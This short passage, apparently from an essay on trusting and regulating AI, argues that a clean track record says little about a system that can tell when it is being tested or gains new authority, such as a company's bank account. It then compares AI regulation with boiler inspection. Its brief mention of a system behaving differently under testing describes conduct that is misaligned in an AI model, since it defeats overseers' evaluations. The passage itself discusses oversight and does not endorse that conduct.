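Experience with a system is enough to justify trusting it only if its early failures are noticeable, do limited harm and resemble the later ones. That is plausible for a translation program or a spam filter, but less so for a system that can tell when it is being tested or one whose powers keep growing. Each extension of a system's authority is a new distribution shift, so a chatbot's clean record in answering questions provides little evidence about what it would do with control of a company's bank account.

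Rules like those for boilers also require something to inspect. Simon and colleagues expect AI to need some regulation, but note that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. A boiler inspector can measure the thickness of the steel and calculate the pressure it will bear, but inspectors of language models have no comparable measurement.
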